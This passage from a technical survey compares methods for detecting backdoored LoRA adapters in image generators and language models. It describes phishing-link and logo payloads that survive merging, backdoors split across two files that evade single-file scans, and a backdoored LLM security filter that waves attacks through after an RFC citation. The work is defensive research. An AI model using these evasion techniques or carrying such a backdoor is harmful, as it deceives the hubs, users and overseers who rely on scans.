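Chen and colleagues merged an oil-painting LoRA containing the phishing backdoor with a clean LoRA for anime-style characters, at three ratios. The table gives the share of images that contained the link.

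| Words in the prompt | Clean LoRA weighted 0.66 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden trigger only | 82.8% | 76.0% | 29.4% |
| Plus the backdoored LoRA's advertised word | 98.6% | 97.6% | 75.2% |
| Plus the clean LoRA's advertised word | 87.6% | 74.0% | 21.8% |
| Plus both advertised words | 98.6% | 97.0% | 72.8% |

Favouring the clean LoRA cut the success rate to 29.4%, but adding both advertised words brought it back to 72.8%. The table suggests that the backdoored LoRA's own word caused all of the recovery, since the clean LoRA's word had no effect or slightly reduced the rate. Chen and colleagues attribute the recovery more broadly to people using the merged LoRA as intended. A scanner that tested the merged file with only the clean LoRA's word would find the link in about a fifth of images, even with the right hidden trigger.

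The words in the prompt made little difference to the sexual payload. At the ratio that most favoured the clean LoRA, the payload's success rate stayed between 46% and 53%.

In another test on Civitai, Chen and colleagues merged a backdoored LoRA with clean ones, one at a time, until the file combined five LoRAs. The logo and the phishing link still appeared in all 100 triggered images at every stage. The merges must have kept the backdoored LoRA at close to full strength, because averaging five LoRAs equally would have reduced it to a fifth, and the phishing payload never appeared at a strength of 0.5. A merge that averaged its LoRAs would probably hide the payload from a scan at 1.0, but a user could bring it back by raising the merged file's strength. Testing at higher strengths is therefore more important for merged files than for others.

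Lyu and colleagues stacked up to four backdoored MasqLoRA files on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For LoRAs that teach an object, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% with one file to 91.6% with four. For style LoRAs, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, which they suggest is because style LoRAs conflict with one another more. Ordinary images also got worse. The CLIP score for styles dropped from 30.6 to 23.4, so many users would presumably give up on such a combination before stacking enough files to hide the backdoor.

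A clean scan of a LoRA is therefore weak evidence about its descendants, and a hub should scan a merged LoRA as a new upload. It should also record which LoRAs went into the merge, as Chen and colleagues recommend. The scanner could then try the advertised words of those LoRAs, including any that the merged file's page leaves out. The hub could also find every descendant of a LoRA that later proves to be backdoored, which hash matching can't do. Hubs may host many merged LoRAs. A Civitai search for "lora merge" that Chen and colleagues cite returned 20,802 results in 2025.

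Uploaders' statements about a LoRA's base model may not be reliable enough. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked a random sample of 80 public language-model LoRAs to see whether the declared base model was correct and whether the weight changes were large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed. In one merge, a single LoRA made for the wrong version of the base model accounted for nearly all of a 12-point difference in measured damage to the model's math ability. Records for image LoRAs may be better or worse. Matrix shapes reveal the model family, but they don't distinguish one Stable Diffusion 1.5 variant from another.

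If a hub already hosts the source LoRAs for a merged file, it could check the claimed ancestry by adding them up with the stated weights and comparing the result with the upload. A large unexplained difference would mean that the record is wrong or that someone changed the file after merging. A match would show only that the record is accurate, and Aharon and colleagues point out that a backdoored LoRA can pass their own two checks.

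### Backdoors that need two LoRAs

All the backdoors so far sit in one file, so a thorough enough scan of that file could in principle find them. *LoRango* describes an exception that uses a pair of LoRAs. Each works as advertised when a user loads it alone, but loading both changes the images in a way the makers chose, with no trigger word needed in the prompt.

| Base model | First LoRA alone | Second LoRA alone | Both together |
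| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 97.9% |
| SDXL | 2.8% | 3.4% | 98.7% |

These are the shares of images that showed the target behaviour, out of 3,000 per setting. Clean versions of the same LoRAs never showed it. The targets included replacing the subject, changing the picture's style, changing an object's material and breaking up the scene. In a smaller test on newer models, the pair produced the target behaviour in 19 of 20 images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 16 of 20 on FLUX.

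A scanner that ranks words cannot detect this backdoor, because no word triggers the payload. Rendering images from one file works slightly better in theory. If 2.8% of images show the target behaviour, a sample of 100 has a 94% chance of including at least one. But a few images with the wrong style or subject look much like ordinary failures to follow a prompt. The hub would be more likely to notice a payload that it bans outright.

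Trying each LoRA with a few popular partners wouldn't help much either. Among four matched pairs, the wrong partner activated the target in only 0.5% of 1,200 images. With the right partner, success rates were 87% to 99% even when the user had also loaded four unrelated LoRAs.

The hub would therefore have to test the pairs themselves. For n LoRAs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A hub with 10,000 LoRAs in one model family would have

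10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

At ten images per pair, this comes to about 500 million images. One GPU rendering 80,000 images a day, roughly the speed of the image-based search described earlier, would need about 17 years. Rendering ten images for each LoRA on its own would take a little over a day. Doubling the number of LoRAs would double the time needed to test them individually and roughly quadruple the time needed to test every pair.

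The hub could test several pairs at once, since the payload mostly survives when extra LoRAs are loaded. Loading six LoRAs together covers 15 pairs, so this would cut the work by at most a factor of 15, which still leaves more than a year on one GPU. The images would also be harder to judge, because stacking LoRAs lowers image quality even when none has a backdoor.

It makes more sense to test the pairs that people use. An attacker who splits a backdoor across two files needs victims to load both, so they have a reason to recommend one on the other's page, or to publish a style and a character that obviously go together. A hub with its own generator also knows which LoRAs its users combine. Generating ten images for each of the 1,000 most common pairs would take one GPU about three hours. This would miss pairs that only a few people know about and pairs that people combine only on their own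 computers.

The hub could also run pairs of LoRAs on its own generator and count the flagged images, as it would for single LoRAs. Detectors that look for a trigger in the prompt can't help with split backdoors, and they are unreliable for some backdoors in single files too. Liu and Zhang gave two of these detectors, GrainPS and NaviT2I, a prompt containing the true trigger for each backdoored LoRA. Both did well on MasqLoRA, flagging 86% to 100% of the files. On PoisonLoRA they flagged 28% and 42% of the files with secret keys, and only 3% and 2% of those with common-word triggers. They also flagged 18% and 26% of clean LoRAs. The detectors did much worse here than their results on similar attacks had suggested, which leaves the finished image as the main evidence for many of these files.

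## How scanning image LoRAs differs from scanning language-model LoRAs

Scanners for language-model LoRAs have higher published scores than any scanner for image LoRAs. Two 2026 papers describe detectors that separated clean from backdoored adapters without error on at least one base model. Easier tests account for some of the difference, but the two kinds of adapter also differ in ways that affect detection.

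### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers. They took one late layer of the language model and examined the adapter's changes to its four attention matrices, which produce the queries, the keys, the values and the layer's output. For each change ΔW they calculated the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, which are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that make it up. They then computed five statistics:

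- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size, ‖ΔW‖
- the concentration, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ), where pⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

E and H describe how evenly the change spreads over its directions. Four equal singular values give E = 0.25 and H = 1.39, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give E = 0.70 and H = 0.94. The reasoning is that a backdoor links a trigger to a response in a simple way, so it should put much of the change into one direction, which would raise E and lower H.

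A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted one regression for each of three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. They then tested each regression on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. The three regressions classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

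No single statistic explains this result. The two measures of size had average AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.65, and the other three statistics ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The best statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

The perfect score covers a narrow range of cases. With 50 clean test adapters per model, the actual false positive rate could still be about 6%. The same two triggers appear in the fitting and test sets, and the clean test adapters come from four of the eight datasets behind the clean fitting set. The test therefore shows that the detector handles new training runs, but it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Each adapter also seems to have changed only the layer the detector reads, because the paper describes the other layers as not fine-tuned. An ordinary adapter changes many layers, and the choice of layer mattered a lot. On a combined 0-to-1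 measure of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79.

### Weight sizes and a battery of phrases

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle studied adapters that turn a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a security filter that labels each prompt as either an attack on an AI system or harmless. The backdoored versions label an attack harmless if it starts with a citation of a particular RFC, a type of numbered internet standard. Lelle tried two scanners on 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 backdoored.

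One scanner reads only the weights. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, it computes

size = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in × d_out)

and then takes the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. Every backdoored adapter had a larger standard deviation than every clean one. The calculation takes less than a second without a GPU. The margin was thin, though, since the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

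This statistic worked poorly on other models. On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, its AUC fell to 0.645. The best of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried reached 0.697 and detected nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. The training seed changed the statistic more than the backdoor did. On Llama 3.2 1B, with three adapters of each kind, the standard deviation was again close to useless, but the average size separated the groups perfectly. Results also depended on rank. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed all three backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32.

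The two papers disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Lelle found that most measures of concentration did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and rejects the idea that a backdoor occupies a few strong directions. However, entropy reached an AUC of 0.917 in the MLP layers (the fully connected layers between the attention layers), which fits the pattern that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe. The papers used different tasks, payloads and layers, so both findings may hold for the adapters each paper tested.

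Lelle's other scanner runs the model. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of 60 known attack prompts and records r, the share that the filter calls harmless. It then computes the mean of r across the phrases and

gap = (largest r) − (mean r)

The gap and the mean each separated the 34 adapters perfectly, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the battery. These backdoors respond to a token rather than the whole phrase, and the five other RFC citations still in the battery were close enough to set off the payload. The most heavily poisoned filter let through 96% of attacks that followed citations of other RFCs, but only 17% of those that followed similar citations of other standards. With no RFC citations in the battery, the gap caught 25 of the 30 backdoored adapters and the mean caught 26, still with no false alarms.

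The gap threshold from the small Qwen model also correctly classified seven adapters for the 7B model and four for Llama. The Llama result was partly luck, because that model had tied the payload to "per", the first word of the citation, and many phrases in the battery started with it. A nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" triggered the payload 85% to 90% of the time in the two strongest adapters.

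A fixed battery did poorly on a different trigger. Lelle trained three more filters on a phrase made mostly of ordinary English words. When nothing in the battery resembled the phrase, their gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean adapter scored 0.029. With the full battery, the clean adapter scored 0.031, a false alarm at the threshold of 0.025. That threshold is based on only four clean adapters, and zero false alarms among four is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

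Neither paper tests an attacker who knows about the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that such an attacker could spread the weight change more evenly over matrices and directions, perhaps making the backdoor less effective. Lelle notes that attackers could pick triggers far from the phrases in common test batteries.

*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, also announces a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. It is a vendor's account of its own work and provides no evidence about image LoRAs.

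### What a clean adapter does

An irrelevant phrase at the start of a prompt should not change a clean security filter's decisions. The clean filter in Lelle's main example let through at most 2% of attacks whichever phrase came first, so a threshold of 2.5 percentage points was reasonable. An image LoRA is supposed to change the picture on most prompts, and to change it more when the user types its advertised trigger word. A threshold that close to zero would flag nearly all image LoRAs.

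Lelle's gap could still be useful for images, because subtracting the mean removes any effect that all phrases share. Suppose that a LoRA shifts the image by an amount s for every phrase, because of its style, and by s + t for the hidden trigger. With m phrases in the battery, the mean is s + t/m, so

gap = (s + t) − (s + t/m) = t(1 − 1/m)

and the style drops out. The image-based search by Chen and colleagues had no such correction, which is one reason a clean LoRA with a strong style could score highly. In practice the style's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so the cancellation would be incomplete. The scanner would also have to leave out the advertised word, which produces a gap in a clean file. This use of the gap appears to be untested on image LoRAs.

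Weight statistics have a similar problem. SCOPE's results suggest that the strongest directions of an image LoRA encode its advertised subject, so high concentration in those directions may be normal in a clean file. The size of the weights is no more reliable as a sign of a backdoor, since it also varies with what a LoRA depicts.

A scanner that flags no clean laboratory-made adapters may still raise false alarms on a hub. TokenScanner flagged about a tenth of popular public LoRAs but none of the clean ones that Liu and Zhang trained to match their backdoored files. The clean language-model adapters were all laboratory-made, and the clean ones in Lelle's main set of 34 differed only in their random seed.

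### Where the signal sits

Lelle used activation patching to find the part of the language model that carries the backdoor. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on triggered prompts while replacing the activity of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with the activity recorded from a clean adapter. If the payload disappeared, those matrices were necessary for it.

Without patching, the backdoor succeeded on 73% of the 30 test prompts. Patching the MLP layers' output matrices cut this to 3% at best, while patching the attention values never brought it below 47%. In this model, the backdoor depended mainly on MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network. A scanner that checks only attention matrices could miss much of such a backdoor, although the experiment used only one backdoored adapter and one clean one.

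On image LoRAs, the PEFTGuard results point to the cross-attention keys and values instead. But most image LoRAs also change the denoiser's other linear layers, and nobody seems to have run a patching experiment on an image LoRA. Such an experiment would show whether scanners that read only the keys and values miss part of the payload.

LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL are easier to scan than language-model LoRAs in one respect, because a scanner can compute how every cross-attention layer responds to a word after running only the text encoder. In a language model, the input to layer 21 depends on all 20 earlier layers, so testing a word there requires running those layers with the adapter applied.

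That advantage shrinks on newer image models. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 pass the text through the same blocks as the image, so the text vectors change from layer to layer, as they do in a language model, and also depend on the partly denoised image. The two transformer models on which Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, still have separate cross-attention layers, so those results are weak evidence of how well it would work on FLUX.

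Language-model LoRAs have an advantage on the output side because a scanner can read the payload from the weights, though only if the backdoor is strong. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues multiplied an adapter's strongest output direction by the model's word table, which shows the words that the direction makes more likely. The payload was a variant of the word "hack". The highest-ranked variant was about fifth on average with the heaviest poisoning and about tenth with medium poisoning. It rarely reached the top 20 with the lightest poisoning and never did in clean adapters.

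The output directions of an image LoRA's value matrices describe image features, and no vocabulary table maps these features to words. A partial substitute might work for backdoors that make the trigger an alias for an existing phrase, such as MasqLoRA from Lyu and colleagues or the secret-key version of PoisonLoRA. Given a candidate trigger, a scanner could look up the ordinary words with the closest vectors, keys or values, and those words would hint at the payload without generating any images. This lookup seems to be untested, and it would not help with a logo or web address that has no name in the vocabulary.

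### Running one test and judging the result

Lelle's battery needs 21 × 60 = 1,260 answers per adapter. Each answer has at most five tokens, so the language model generates no more than 6,300 tokens. Generating 1,260 images at 30 denoising steps each would take 37,800 passes through the denoiser. At the speed of Chen and colleagues' search, that would take about 23 minutes of GPU time per LoRA, so scanning 875 uploads a day would require 14 GPUs.

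Running a fixed battery of phrases is practical for images, though it takes more compute than for text. The image-based search was far slower because it explored thousands of prompts. A battery of 21 phrases may miss the trigger, so a better option is to use each file's weights to choose the phrases, as TokenScanner and SCOPE do, and render only those.

Randomness also adds to the compute needed to scan image LoRAs. Lelle's filter always picks the most likely next token, so a prompt gets the same answer every time. An image depends on its starting noise, so a scanner may need to generate many images per phrase to detect a payload that appears only some of the time.

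A language model also provides a more informative score. It assigns a number to each of the two possible labels, and the margin between them shows how close a phrase came to changing the answer. Lelle used this margin to search for triggers, starting from 64 random phrases and improving the best by changing one token at a time. The search separated all three backdoored adapters from the three clean ones. The evolutionary search on image LoRAs had no signal this informative and failed to find its triggers.

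The security filter also makes the payload easy to define. It has two possible labels, and a backdoor is only useful to an attacker if it turns "attack" into "harmless". The scanner therefore needs no list of payloads and can check each answer by matching text. Image LoRAs have no comparable definition of a wrong answer.

Automatic image judges also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues had people recheck the images in which GPT-4o found no payload. GPT-4o missed some payloads, and it also raised false alarms in their test on 500 labelled images. The published percentages imply that it reported a logo in 10 images without one and correctly found no logo in at most eight others. A sample of at most 18 clean images is too small for a reliable error rate, but a judge that was wrong on half of clean images would be useless to a hub.

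This difference comes partly from the tasks being compared. An adapter for a general chatbot could insert propaganda or insecure code into long answers, and matching two labels would not detect either. Judging those answers would be about as hard as judging images.

### Ranks, strengths and collections of examples

Lelle's results on rank raise a concern for image hubs, whose LoRAs come in many ranks. A hub would need separate thresholds for each combination of model family, rank and set of changed layers, and enough clean LoRAs in each group to set them.

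The recommended strength of an image LoRA also complicates scanning. If a maker doubles all the weight changes and halves the recommended strength, the images stay the same, but a threshold on weight size can give a different result. Lelle's standard deviation has this flaw, as do σ₁ and ‖ΔW‖, two of the five statistics used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The other three, concentration, entropy and kurtosis, don't change when all the weights grow by the same factor, and they were the stronger statistics on language models.

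Entropy still depends on the rank r because its maximum is log r, which is 2.77 for rank 16 and 4.85 for rank 128. Dividing by log r would help. Merging is harder to correct for, because a backdoor from one LoRA accounts for a smaller share of the merged file's changes.

Image and language-model LoRA scanning no longer differ much in the number of labelled examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had 600 adapters for each language model. Liu and Zhang's collection of image LoRAs is larger, covers four attacks rather than two triggers, and includes clean files from real hubs. But the image collections lack variety in base models. Almost all the backdoored files modify Stable Diffusion 1.5, and no comparable set exists for FLUX.

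### Methods tried on both kinds of adapter

The table sets out what researchers have tried on each side.

| Method | Language-model LoRAs | Image LoRAs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier that reads full attention changes (PEFTGuard) | 98–100% accuracy on familiar attacks | Caught every backdoored file, but flagged at least 32% of clean ones |
| Five statistics for each attention matrix | No errors on 100 test adapters for each of three models | Untested |
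| Spread of sizes across matrices | AUC of 1.000 on one Qwen model and 0.645 on a larger one | Untested for backdoors |
| Fixed battery of phrases | Works if a phrase resembles the trigger | Untested |
| Search for the trigger by running the model | Separated six adapters perfectly | Missed both triggers |
| Ranking the vocabulary by the LoRA's response | Not tried in either 2026 paper | Flagged 96.6% of backdoored and 11.0% of clean files |

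A detection signal can also reverse when a method is moved from one kind of model to another. Lelle tried STRIP, an older test that adds random text to a triggered input and assumes a backdoored model's answer will stay the same. On six adapters its AUC was 0.0, so it ranked them exactly backwards. The clean filters kept giving the "attack" label, while the backdoored ones wavered between the trigger and the added text. UFID, which detects triggered prompts for image generators, relies on much the same assumption as STRIP. An image hub that borrowed a signal from language models would need to check its direction on clean and backdoored image LoRAs before setting a threshold.

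The easiest experiment still to be done is to compute the five statistics on the 1,680 image LoRAs that Liu and Zhang collected. Most of them change cross-attention keys and values, and the calculation needs neither prompts nor images. The public clean files would be a much harder test than the laboratory adapters were. If the statistics worked well, hubs could combine them as a second score with TokenScanner's, which uses different information from the same weights. If they flagged many clean LoRAs with a strong style or a single subject, that would confirm that concentration is normal in image LoRAs and a poor sign of a backdoor.
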